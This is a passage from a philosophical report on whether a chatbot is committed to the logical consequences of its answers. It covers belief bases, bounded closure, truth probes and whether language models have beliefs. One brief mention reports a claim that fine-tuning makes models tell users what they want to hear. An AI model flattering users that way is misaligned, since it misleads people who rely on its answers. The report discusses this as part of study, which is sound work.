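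*Dialethic Dialogue* describes one of the later systems. A statement normally goes into both participants' stores, on the assumption that people accept what they hear unless they object. Anyone who disagrees has to deny the statement or withdraw it. The stores are not deductively closed and need not be consistent. If a store contains a contradiction, nothing happens until the other participant notices it and demands that the store's owner resolve it.

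A patient could record a chatbot's answers and their short consequences on a sheet of paper. If two entries conflict, she can put a question mark beside both and go on using the others. If the record had to be closed under classical inference, she would have to add every statement, because a contradiction implies them all. The record also shows which statements the chatbot could withdraw. In *Belief Sets and Commitment Stores*, Girle (1997) compares work on commitment stores, which are records of a speaker's commitments, with the theory of belief change. He argues that withdrawing a statement from a store is essentially the same process as contraction, the removal of a belief.

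### What a correction leaves behind

Contraction, in which a speaker withdraws a statement and puts nothing in its place, provides a third argument for the finite view. What should remain after the withdrawal depends on what the speaker originally said. The same was true in the more complex steel subsidy example, where Abe and Bob both learned that one of their beliefs was false.

Let p be "the pharmacy closes at 5" and q be "the clinic closes at 5". One model has asserted p and q. Another has asserted p and "p if and only if q". The first model's statements imply "p if and only if q", and the second model's statements imply q, so the two sets of statements have the same closure.

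Then the pharmacy's hours turn out to have come from an old leaflet, and both models withdraw p. The standard method finds the largest parts of each list that do not imply p. For {p, q} the only one is {q}, so the first model still holds that the clinic closes at 5. For {p, p if and only if q} it is {p if and only if q}, which implies nothing about when the clinic closes. The second model should now answer that it doesn't know, since its only reason for q was p.

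The method gives no clear answer when applied to the closure that the two lists share. Deleting p alone is not enough, because the closure also contains q and "p if and only if q", which together imply p. Considering only statements about these two closing times, the largest subsets that do not imply p are the closure of q and the closure of "p if and only if q". The shared closure gives no reason to prefer either. A cautious reasoner could keep only what the two subsets share, that if the pharmacy closes at 5, the clinic does too, but that would be wrong for both models.

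Defenders of closed sets have a standard reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. They pair the closed set with a rule for choosing among its subsets, and give the two speakers different rules. This produces the right results, but someone still has to choose each speaker's rule, and the obvious way to do that is to look at what the speaker said.

Closed sets have a second difficulty with corrections, caused by the trivial consequences that Harman called clutter. In an example from the same entry, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should now believe only that, but under standard contraction of a closed set, the beliefs in the son and the daughter return as well. The original closed set contains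 the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", because the belief that she had a son implies it. This conditional survives the contraction because it does not imply that she had a child. Once the reader again believes that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son, and a similar one implies that she had a daughter. A base containing only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter" has no such conditionals, so the problem does not arise. Hansson (1992), in *In defense of base contraction*, considers the handling of repeated changes the most important advantage of bases.

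A base does not hold everything needed for a correction, though. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, consider someone who believes p and q and learns that at least one of them is false. She should keep whichever she is surer of. They use this example against closed sets, but the base {p, q} doesn't record which one that is either. A useful record of a chatbot's answers would also have to note where each came from or how firmly the model stated it.

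The argument from corrections does not refute Levi either. Every base has a closure, so a person can agree with Hansson about how to withdraw a statement and still hold the speaker, at each moment, to everything the remaining base implies. The argument does establish that the finite list comes first. Whoever corrects a model has to change the list and then work out the consequences again.

### Disowned consequences and accidents of wording

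If speakers are committed only to their exact words, they can disown conclusions that everyone else can see. Beth, in Williams's example, could agree to all four of Ada's statements about the murder and take no position when Ada says that they implicate the butler. A chatbot could frustrate patients by telling them that the clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday and that 3 July is a Friday, then declining to say when it closes on 3 July.

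A finite list also depends on how the speaker phrased things. Suppose a model says "The pharmacy and the clinic both close at 5" in one sentence. In a base, this is the single statement "p and q", where p gives the pharmacy's hours and q the clinic's. Withdrawing p means giving up the whole statement, including the clinic's hours. Had the model used two sentences, the clinic's hours would have stayed. It is hard to believe that a speaker's remaining commitments should depend on that difference. Falakh and colleagues use the term syntax independence for the requirement that the result of a change depend only on what the inputs mean, not on their form. They say this is often expected, though slightly controversial, and note that Hansson's approach lets form matter.

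Splitting every "and" sentence into its parts before storing it would fix this case, but the record would still partly depend on wording. The lists {p, q} and {p, p if and only if q} contain the same information, each divided into two claims, and logic does not determine which division is right. Hansson's supporters can reply that the difference between the lists is real, because the speakers had different reasons. But then the record should follow the speaker's reasons, and the sentences are only evidence of them. That evidence is less reliable for a language model, which may phrase the same answer differently on each run.

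The dialogue systems handle disowned conclusions better. *Dialethic Dialogue* describes a system in which nobody may withdraw or challenge a conditional whose second part is an "immediate consequence" of its first. Suppose the chatbot has made its two statements and the patient says, "So the clinic closes at 5 pm on 3 July." If the chatbot rejects this, she can demand a resolution, and the chatbot must either withdraw one of its two statements or affirm the conclusion. It can still change its mind about the Friday hours, as Harman would want.

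What participants are committed to then depends on which consequences count as immediate. They must settle this before they start, because the rules do not let them argue about it during the conversation. The logician John Woods complained that two people who disagree about Disjunctive Syllogism can never use the system to settle their disagreement. Graham Priest and Jim Mackenzie suggested choosing the principles that people actually accept or use in argument. This suits chatbots well, because users will act on the inferences they ordinarily make, though logicians may dislike settling a question of validity this way. A list of commitments that includes immediate consequences is already a form of bounded closure.

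### Theories of bounded closure

Computer scientists have proposed several ways to describe an agent that believes only some of the consequences of its beliefs. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, separates explicit beliefs, which an agent holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. His logic allows an agent's information to support both a statement and its negation, which prevents explosion. It also allows an agent to explicitly believe p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q. But an agent that explicitly believes p must also explicitly believe "p or q", for any q. A standard for commitments should do the reverse. Under this one, a chatbot that said the clinic closes at 5 on Fridays would be committed to "the clinic closes at 5 on Fridays or Saturn has rings", but might not be committed to the clinic's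 hours on Friday 3 July.

A limit based on awareness would exclude the remark about Saturn. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed several logics without omniscience, including one in which agents must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* describes the standard view that grew out of such work, on which explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness, and argues for replacing it. In a conversation only about a clinic, a limit based on awareness would exclude disjunctions about planets and ulcers, but not difficult conclusions that use only familiar concepts. For example, in the row of 100 lamps, where each lamp is in the same state as the one before it or in the opposite state, anyone aware of the lamps is aware of every concept in the conclusion about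 lamp 100.

*A Deductive Model of Belief* (Konolige, 1983) limits the rules of inference instead. An agent has a base of sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and it believes whatever those rules can derive from the base. An agent that cannot reason by cases, for instance, might know that Dr Shah or Dr Lee is on duty, that the clinic is open if Dr Shah is on duty, and that it is open if Dr Lee is, but not conclude that it is open. Konolige's thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, also represents what an agent does not know by limiting the information available to it.

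Kaplan and Schubert (2000) assume only that an agent extends its beliefs by some finite computation that meets certain conditions. One attraction of their logic is that an agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by running the other's computation itself. With chatbots, a user would be able to find out what a model infers by running a copy of it.

All these theories describe what an agent believes, so it is risky to use them as standards for what it may be held to. If a model is committed only to what its own mechanism derives, it can never have a closure gap. A chatbot that fails to combine its two statements about the clinic would have no commitment about 3 July, and a model that reasons worse would be responsible for less. A limit on responsibility must therefore be based on something other than the model's performance.

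*Minimal Rationality* (1986), by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, comes closer to such a standard. Cherniak argued that an agent must make some of the appropriate inferences from its beliefs to count as having beliefs at all, but need not make all of them. It is reasonable to expect only the feasible ones. Remote consequences can take impractically long to find, and a long argument that joins many uncertain claims is more likely to contain an error. *Belief Revision and Epistemic Value*, a 1998 dissertation, makes the standard explicitly normative. It limits an agent's commitments to sentences she should be able to grasp, and ties them to the standards of her communities.

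The inferences that are feasible for a person may be quite different from those that are feasible for a language model. The inferences users would readily make are the better guide, because the case for holding models to consequences rests largely on what users do with the answers. The woman with the ulcer can combine two statements about ibuprofen in her head, and she may act on the conclusion even if the model could not easily derive it.

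### The collapse argument

Bounded closure needs more than a rule that anyone committed to some statements is also committed to what follows from them in one step. The rule also applies to the conclusions it produces, so whatever follows from those in one step becomes a commitment too. Repeating this makes the last line of any derivation from the original statements a commitment, however long the derivation is. If the permitted steps are enough to derive every logical consequence, as they are in standard proof systems, the rule gives full closure.

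Suppose a model says that lamp 1 is on, and then says whether each later lamp matches the one before. Each lamp's state follows in one step from the state of the previous lamp, so after 99 steps the model is committed to the state of lamp 100, although the rule seemed to require only the easiest inferences. Konolige's model of belief also allows such long chains. It avoids full closure by leaving out some rules of inference, but it doesn't limit how often an agent may apply the others. An agent with just the rule about matching lamps would have to believe the conclusion about lamp 100, while an agent without reasoning by cases would not have to believe the conclusion of the much shorter argument about the two doctors.

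The way out is to count from the original statements. A speaker is committed to a conclusion if some derivation reaches it from those statements in at most k steps. A conclusion that the speaker has not affirmed does not become a new starting point. Suppose that a chatbot has told a patient four things:

- The clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday.
- 3 July 2026 is a Friday.
- The prescription desk is open only while the clinic is open.
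- Anyone who finds the desk closed on 3 July has to wait until Monday 6 July.

The conclusions then lie at different distances:

| Conclusion | Steps from the original statements |
|---|---|
| The clinic closes at 5 pm on 3 July. | 1 |
| The clinic is closed at 6 pm on 3 July. | 2 |
| The prescription desk is closed at 6 pm on 3 July. | 3 |
| Anyone who comes to the desk at 6 pm on 3 July has to wait until Monday. | 4 |

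With a limit of two steps, the chatbot is committed to the claim that the clinic is closed at 6 pm. If the patient asks whether she can collect her prescription at that time, answering "I don't know" is unhelpful but breaks no commitment. Under the one-step rule, the chatbot would have been committed to all four conclusions.

The limit does block the collapse, but it is difficult to explain to the patient why the chatbot's responsibility should end between the second step and the third, when the third is no harder. Any other limit would have the same problem at a different step. A limit can still be sensible, as a speed limit is, even though nobody thinks that one more mile per hour makes the difference between safe and dangerous driving.

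The order of questions also matters. If the patient first asks whether the clinic is closed at 6 pm and the chatbot says yes, inference steps are now counted from that answer too, so the conclusion about the prescription desk is only one step away. A patient could lead the chatbot through all four conclusions in this way. This differs from the earlier collapse because the chatbot affirms each conclusion in turn and could have stopped to take back an earlier statement. But two patients who heard the same four statements may be able to hold the chatbot to different things, depending on what they asked next.

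To prevent this, the record could note how each answer was derived. *Revisable Justified Belief* (Baltag, Renne and Smets, 2015) develops a logic in which each belief has a term showing the steps that support it. The chatbot's answer about 6 pm would then remain two steps from the original statements even after the chatbot had said it aloud. It is better to let the count start again. Otherwise the chatbot would be less accountable for telling the patient flatly that the clinic is closed at 6 pm than for its other flat assertions, which seems worse for her.

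A limit on the number of steps also depends on what counts as a step. The first two rows of the table could easily be one step, and if "infer any logical consequence" counted as a step, a limit of one would already give full closure. Baltag and colleagues faced a version of this problem. An earlier system had a rule for replacing a condition with any provably equivalent one, which took a single step however long the proof of equivalence was. They replaced this rule and other powerful principles with smaller ones, so that the terms would better reflect the reasoning. Difficulty could also be measured by the kind of step. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* distinguishes chaining rules together from splitting a problem into cases. A limit could allow long chains but few case splits, which would help in the prescription desk example but would again count the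 consequences in the lamp example as commitments.

Even a limit of two inferences does not prevent explosion, because the proof about ibuprofen needed only two after the two contradictory answers. A model that had flatly contradicted itself would still be committed to everything. The three clinic answers need only four inferences, two to conclude that the clinic is closed at 6 pm and two more to reach any statement. The limit therefore needs a further condition, for example that the original statements used in a derivation must be jointly consistent. The chatbot would then be committed to the clinic's being closed at 6 pm, because of its first two answers, and to its being open, because of its third, but to nothing about ibuprofen. If each inference uses at most two premises, a derivation of k steps starts from at most k + 1 statements, so with a limit of two nobody has to check more than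 three statements at a time for consistency.

A contradiction can also take more steps to derive than the limit allows. Johnson and Shapiro studied computer systems that do not derive all the consequences of what they store, and warned that an inconsistency may be hidden among the consequences a system has not derived. When the 100 claims in the original lamp example are inconsistent, any 99 of them can still be true together, so no derivation of a few steps will reveal the problem. Someone who accepts a limit on consequences can still say that a model which makes all 100 claims has gone wrong, but they must then separately require everything the model has said to be jointly consistent, however many steps it takes to find a contradiction.

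## Whether theories of human belief fit a transformer

Levi's closed sets contain what a person is committed to believing, and Hansson's finite bases contain what a person explicitly believes. Both theories are about believers, so neither describes a language model if it believes nothing. A patient could still keep a list of a chatbot's answers, but philosophers' reasons for wanting beliefs to be consistent or closed might not apply to that list.

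### Whether there is a believer

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan holds that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words. Some of these sequences state propositions, but only the people asking the questions know how the propositions relate to truth. He allows that a model stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) adds that if such a system has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens in its training text. A chatbot that says the clinic closes at 5 might then believe only that "5" often follows "the clinic closes at". Its beliefs could be closed under every rule of logic and still include nothing about the clinic, because facts about which words occur together don't imply when the clinic closes.

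In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. An investor may care only about her returns and still need beliefs about which firms will do well. Likewise, keeping track of what is true could help a network predict text. For example, representing the calendar helps it continue "3 July 2026 falls on a". Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models have beliefs. They consider the question largely empirical, because only some tasks reward accurate beliefs.

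### Truth as the standard of correctness

A model that represents the world accurately because this helps with prediction may still not have beliefs about it. In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists grant that models represent the world and ask whether any of their representations are beliefs. On their account, truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a representation is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, even if the belief gives them confidence in the kitchen, whereas someone who only imagines it is not.

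Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, has a different standard of success. An internal state succeeds if it helps the model assign the right probabilities to the next token. Suppose the training text repeatedly says that a clinic closes at 5, when it actually closes at 7. A state that represents the clinic as closing at 5 is then false but successful. According to the paper, the same standard applies to a model that builds a detailed picture of the world to predict text. If a simpler but inaccurate picture fitted the text better, it would be more successful. On this account, a model with only pre-training therefore has no beliefs.

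The paper describes three ways in which a model's states might acquire truth as their standard:

- Fine-tuning: after pre-training, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights towards answers with higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, the internal states acquire the further job of being true.
- Perception: a camera or another sensor feeds the model information about its surroundings, and its states change in response.
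- Curated data: developers select the training text because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

The paper admits that these routes are not secure. Raters reward what they believe to be true, and a camera shows only how things appear, though a similar doubt arises about human eyesight. Fine-tuning also rewards other qualities, such as being helpful or concise. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) take a less favourable view in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, where they say that fine-tuning makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If fine-tuning sets that standard, a false but welcome answer would not be defective.

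Language models learn from incoherent text, so it is unclear why they should be required to be coherent. If some websites say that a clinic closes at 5 and others say 6, a model that captures the text accurately will reflect the disagreement. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence conflicts. *Are language models rational?* therefore argues that a norm of consistency applies to a model only once its states aim at truth, since inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. Contradictions can make such a model irrational, whereas a model whose states do not yet aim at truth is arational, like a toaster, and breaks no rule by contradicting itself.

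Commercial chatbots have had both kinds of training, which makes their contradictions hard to interpret. A chatbot that gives three inconsistent answers about the clinic may have failed at coherence or succeeded in modelling inconsistent text. To distinguish these possibilities, Hofweber's colleague Peter Hase and others trained a new model on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. *Are language models rational?* reports that the model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in its training text, and says this largely supports the idea that rational norms influence models. But a model that only fit its data would seem to show the same pattern.

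### From consistency to closure

The argument from truth supports consistency because an inconsistent set must contain a falsehood. We can tell that at least one of the three answers is wrong without calling the clinic. A closure gap doesn't guarantee a falsehood. If the model affirms the Friday hours and the date but says "I don't know" about 6 pm, both of its statements may be true, and abstaining does not add a false one.

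Drawing the missing conclusion can even increase the number of false beliefs. Suppose the clinic closes at 7 pm on Fridays. A model that believes the clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday, and that 3 July is a Friday, has one false belief. If it also concludes that the clinic is closed at 6 pm on 3 July, it has two, and it can make the same mistake about every other Friday.

The aim of acquiring true beliefs, as well as avoiding false ones, gives a model reason to find out things that matter to someone, whether by inference or by looking them up, but it doesn't single out the consequences of what the model already believes. One could object that a model that believes two true premises and never draws the conclusion has missed a truth. But it also misses a truth whenever it doesn't know how many chairs the clinic has, and Harman's trivial disjunctions are truths that nobody needs.

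*Are language models rational?* takes a 1998 theorem by the philosopher James Joyce about how close credences come to the truth and applies it to models. The Brier score measures this distance by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its statement, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Joyce proved that if someone's credences break the axioms of probability, some set of credences that obeys the axioms has a lower score, and so is closer to the truth, however the facts turn out.

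Let p be "the clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday" and q be "the clinic closes at 5 pm on the first Friday of July". Since p implies q, the axioms require credence in q to be at least as high as credence in p. Suppose a model gives p a credence of 0.9 but is undecided about q, at 0.5. The table compares its Brier score with that of a model that gives both statements 0.7. The table has no row for p true and q false because that combination is impossible.

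| The facts | Score with 0.9 for p and 0.5 for q | Score with 0.7 for both |
|---|---|---|
| p and q are both true | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| p is false and q is true | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| p and q are both false | 1.06 | 0.98 |

The undecided model does worse in every row. So if "I don't know" expresses a middling credence, the aim of accuracy counts against some closure gaps. The model could close such a gap by becoming less confident of p instead of affirming q. The argument covers only conclusions that follow from a single premise. When a conclusion needs several premises, the model's credence in it can be lower than its credence in any of them without breaking the axioms. An "I don't know" may also express no credence at all, for example when a developer has trained the model not to discuss a subject.

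### What a belief-like representation would have to do

The argument from truth concerns the purpose of beliefs and gives no method for finding one inside a network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal mark that a model uses to distinguish true sentences from false ones. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Payment gives a model no incentive, but researchers can inspect every number in the network. They often use a probe, a small separate program that takes some of these numbers while the model processes a sentence and estimates whether the model treats the sentence as true.

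Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for calling what a probe finds belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the facts, the representation mostly marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: the marks on different sentences fit together.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
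- Use: the model relies on the representation to decide what to write. If researchers change the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

Coherence requires full beliefs to be logically consistent, or nearly so, and credences to come close to obeying the axioms of probability. It also requires that sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", get the same result. Finally, the representation should be "rich", meaning that if a method works for two sentences, it also works for their conjunction and other logical combinations.

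Early probes did badly on these tests. Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell for LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model, and reported that its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences with "not". Collin Burns and colleagues had trained a different kind of probe to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a version of this probe for LLaMA 30b met that condition almost perfectly, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, little better than guessing.

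Coherence is weak evidence that a probe has found truth, because many other properties also satisfy it. For example, any sentence either is or isn't both true and commonly believed, so the probabilities of these two cases add up to 1, just as they do for truth. A probe could therefore find a perfectly coherent pattern that represents popular opinion.

The coherence criterion requires closure if the model marks every sentence as either true or false. Richness does not require closure, because the model only needs some attitude to each combination of sentences, and that attitude could be indecision. But a model that marks every sentence as true or false has no way to be undecided. If it marks the Friday hours and the date as true, it can't mark "the clinic is closed at 6 pm on 3 July" as false without inconsistency, so it must mark the conclusion as true to stay consistent. The same reasoning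 applies to every consequence, so any consistent set of this kind is deductively closed. A closure gap is possible only if the representation allows uncertainty. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for both kinds of representation, since they say the internal mark can be either a true-or-false label or a level of confidence.

Uniformity also matters for closure because a model that keeps track of truth in several unconnected ways may have no single set of beliefs to which closure could apply. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern that distinguished true from false sentences about cities differed between positive and negative sentences, which Herrmann and Levinstein call weak evidence against uniformity.

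### What a model would say if someone asked

Many philosophers understand belief through behaviour. On a dispositional account, a model believes whatever it would consistently affirm when asked. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) quote such a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and use it to test older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They ask questions in sets of three. For example, a model that says yes to "birds have wings" and to "a blackbird is a bird" should also say yes to "blackbirds have wings". Claude-instant-1.2 was the most accurate and the most coherent. The scoring considers only yes and no, so a model could not leave a closure gap by accepting the premises and taking no position on the conclusion.

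Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act. Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) relies on behaviour alone, but tests it more thoroughly than direct questions do. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. They asked for a probability in some prompts and a decision in others. They used some of a model's responses to estimate its degree of belief in each case as a single number, then used that number to predict the model's other responses.

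For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the method's predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the best cases, simply asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, were much harder to predict, and their decisions changed with the wording of the prompt. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't is worth taking, on average, whenever the event's probability is above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet than when it told them to act above one third.

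This is the best available evidence that a capable model can have something like a stable belief about a single question. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. The study is also limited as evidence about closure, because each case contains only one unknown. It shows that a model's responses about one patient's kidney disease are consistent with one another, but it does not test whether a model that believes two separate things also believes what follows from them.

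The dispositional account also changes what "finite" means in this debate. Suppose a model would say, if asked, that the clinic employs fewer than 10 nurses. It would presumably also say that the clinic employs fewer than 11, fewer than 12, and so on for as long as anyone cared to ask. The set of things it would affirm has no practical end, yet the model may still answer "I don't know" about 6 pm on 3 July after affirming both premises. The set is endless and not closed. (Strictly speaking, a context window holds only so much text, so the number of possible questions is finite. With 100,000 different tokens and room for a million of them, there are 10^5,000,000 possible sequences of full length.)

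The answers a model has stated form a short list, but the answers it is disposed to give do not. A model can have endlessly many beliefs without those beliefs being fully closed under logical inference. Its dispositions also depend on how much reasoning it does before it answers, so they are a poor measure of what it should be responsible for. Konolige's theory is a poor measure for the same reason.

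### Whose commitments they are

So far, this report has attributed all three answers about the clinic to "the model", but they came from separate conversations. Wilder asks whether beliefs belong to the base model, the model together with its instructions, or the model together with a whole conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the answers that the philosopher David Chalmers has considered: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance that may run across several machines, and a virtual thread. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and attributes "quasi-beliefs" to them.

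The character a model plays is another candidate. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defends the virtual instance as a possible mind because the network's attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, links the successive moments of a conversation. The paper also considers two views based on personas, the stable characters that models seem to adopt. One ties the mind to a persona in a particular instance, and the other ties it to a persona of the model as a whole.

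What counts as a contradiction depends on which of these answers is correct. Two relevant cases are the three inconsistent clinic answers and a conversation in which a user asks a chatbot to play a doctor who recommends a drug and then one who warns against it.

| Who is responsible for the answers | Three clinic answers in separate conversations | Two doctors in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A contradiction | A contradiction, unless role-play is exempt |
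| One conversation | No contradiction, because each conversation contains one answer | A contradiction, unless role-play is exempt |
| A character in one conversation | No contradiction | No contradiction |
| A character across conversations | A contradiction if the same character gave all three answers | No contradiction |

Treating every answer a model can produce as a commitment of its weights is too strict. Sampling can produce both a yes and a no to the same question, so the weights would have contradictory commitments on every question about which the model is uncertain. It is more reasonable to count only what the model reliably affirms, as the dispositional account suggests.

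Treating each conversation separately seems too lenient, because the chatbot could give a different closing time in every new conversation without contradicting itself. Its "I don't know" in the third conversation would also be blameless, since nobody stated the premises there. But the chatbot has the same weights in all the conversations, and if the third user asked about the Friday hours and the date, it would probably affirm both. On a dispositional account, it therefore already holds the premises in the third conversation, and the closure gap lies within that conversation alone.

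Smolin and Wilder measured how far conversations with the same weights differ. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. In each area, they collected 750 responses per model about 30 cases. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, though responses that followed the same reasoning were generally more useful. What a model seems to believe therefore depends on both its weights and the conversation.

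The choice is still hard when characters disagree. Wilder contrasts a model that is only a platform for simulating different agents with one that has beliefs of its own beneath the characters. If the model is only a platform, the two doctors are no more inconsistent than two actors in a play. If it has its own beliefs, some disagreements might show that those beliefs are incoherent. The distinction matters less if the clinic is responsible for whatever its chatbot tells patients.

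### Belief in compartments

Human beliefs can also conflict without the believer noticing. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. As with the clinic answers, any two of these beliefs are compatible but all three are not. In a 1982 paper, Lewis explained that his beliefs were in separate fragments, which guided him in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view to explain why people miss consequences of what they believe.

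Suppose each fragment is deductively closed, and a person believes everything that is in at least one of them. The person's beliefs are then closed under single-premise inference, because whatever a belief implies is in the same fragment as the belief. But they need not be closed under conjunction. If one fragment contains the Friday hours and another contains the date, the person may not believe the conclusion about 3 July, because no fragment has to contain both premises. Fragmentation also limits the damage from contradictions. If one fragment contains the belief that the clinic is open at 6 pm and another contains the belief that it isn't, no single fragment implies everything.

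Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a theory of decision. They represent a person's state of mind by several sets of credences, each linked to a condition under which the person makes a choice. When the person's attention shifts, more "obvious" logical information can become available. Andy Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) discusses their example of Watson, who obviously ought to look at a certain note. Standard decision theory doesn't imply that he should, because it cannot represent someone who has failed to work out what his own beliefs imply.

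Fragmentation fits a language model in some respects. A model has one set of weights, but the information it uses depends on the prompt, much as the information a person uses depends on the situation. A chain of thought can act like a shift of attention, because each step it adds to the context may make the next step easy. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a second explanation of why people miss consequences, which is how they process information. To test which explanation applies when a model answers "I don't know" about 6 pm on 3 July, a user can put both premises in the prompt and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, it probably lacked access to a premise the first time. If it still fails, it had the information but could not combine it.

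The comparison becomes less accurate with this second kind of failure, because Lewis's fragments are consistent and closed, while a single conversation with a chatbot may be neither. The faulty proofs in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests illustrate this.

The difference affects whether a direct question can expose a conflict. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) applies a theorem by the logician William Craig to beliefs that people keep in compartments. If two bodies of belief are jointly inconsistent, one implies a sentence in their shared vocabulary and the other implies its negation. Suppose a chatbot tells one patient that the clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday and that 3 July is a Friday. It tells another that the nurse is working at 6 pm on 3 July and that the clinic is open whenever the nurse is working. The shared sentence is "the clinic is closed at 6 pm on 3 July".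 If the chatbot's commitments in each conversation were closed under inference, asking about 6 pm in both would reveal the conflict. They may not be, so it could answer "I don't know" both times. The theorem also concerns only two compartments at a time, and if the three original clinic answers are in three separate conversations, no two of them conflict.

Fragments of a human mind also last longer than a model's, and a person can reconcile them. When Lewis saw that his three beliefs conflicted, he could correct them for good. If a patient copies all three clinic answers into a new conversation, the chatbot may detect the contradiction and withdraw one. But the correction normally lasts only for that conversation, and the next patient may get the same wrong answer.

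## How the risk of error grows when answers are combined

Either of two answers could be wrong, so relying on both is usually riskier than relying on one. This is a reason to reject closure under conjunction, even for a perfect reasoner who considers both answers together. It differs from David Lewis's case. He could believe two things without believing their conjunction because he kept them in separate fragments of his beliefs.

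### High probability and the lottery

Henry Kyburg agreed with Levi that belief is a kind of commitment. In *Rational Belief*, Kyburg (1983) says he is committed to theorems of arithmetic that he is too ignorant to recognise, because they follow from axioms he accepts. But he denies that people are committed to whatever follows from all their accepted statements taken together. He thinks that demand is implausible for claims about the world, however much time anyone has, so his objection differs from Harman's point about limited time and memory.

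Kyburg accepts a statement when it is probable enough, given a body of evidence that is not currently in question. Suppose the evidence shows that a coin is very nearly fair. The probability that the next seven tosses all land heads is below 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.99 he accepts that at least one will land tails. The threshold depends on the stakes. In ordinary life, people seldom consider bets at odds longer than 20 to 1, which suggests a threshold of 0.95, while someone buying insurance might need 0.99 or 0.999.

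In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, so under the rule we accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If accepting two statements always made their conjunction acceptable, we would have to accept that every ticket will lose, although we know that one will win. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) reports that Kyburg wanted to abandon or at least restrict the conjunction rule, and called the habit of insisting on it everywhere "conjunctivitis".

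One could accept "this ticket will lose" for some tickets and not others, but Kyburg calls this "grotesquely arbitrary", since the evidence about each ticket is the same. One could also accept nothing about any ticket, but he objects that this would undermine ordinary statistical tests, which reject a hypothesis because the observed result would be too improbable if the hypothesis were true. Measurement raises the same problem. A carpenter compares each board for a bookshelf with the next and finds no difference in length, yet the first board is clearly longer than the last. Each comparison is acceptable, but they can't all be exactly right.

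Kyburg therefore holds that a deductive argument commits people to its conclusion only if they accept the conjunction of its premises. Closure still holds for inferences from a single premise, because whatever follows from a statement is at least as probable as the statement itself.

### How much risk a conclusion inherits

Suppose each of a model's answers has a 99% chance of being correct. If its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one answer doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the probability that n answers are all correct is 0.99^n. This probability is just under one half for 69 answers and about 0.00004 for 1,000.

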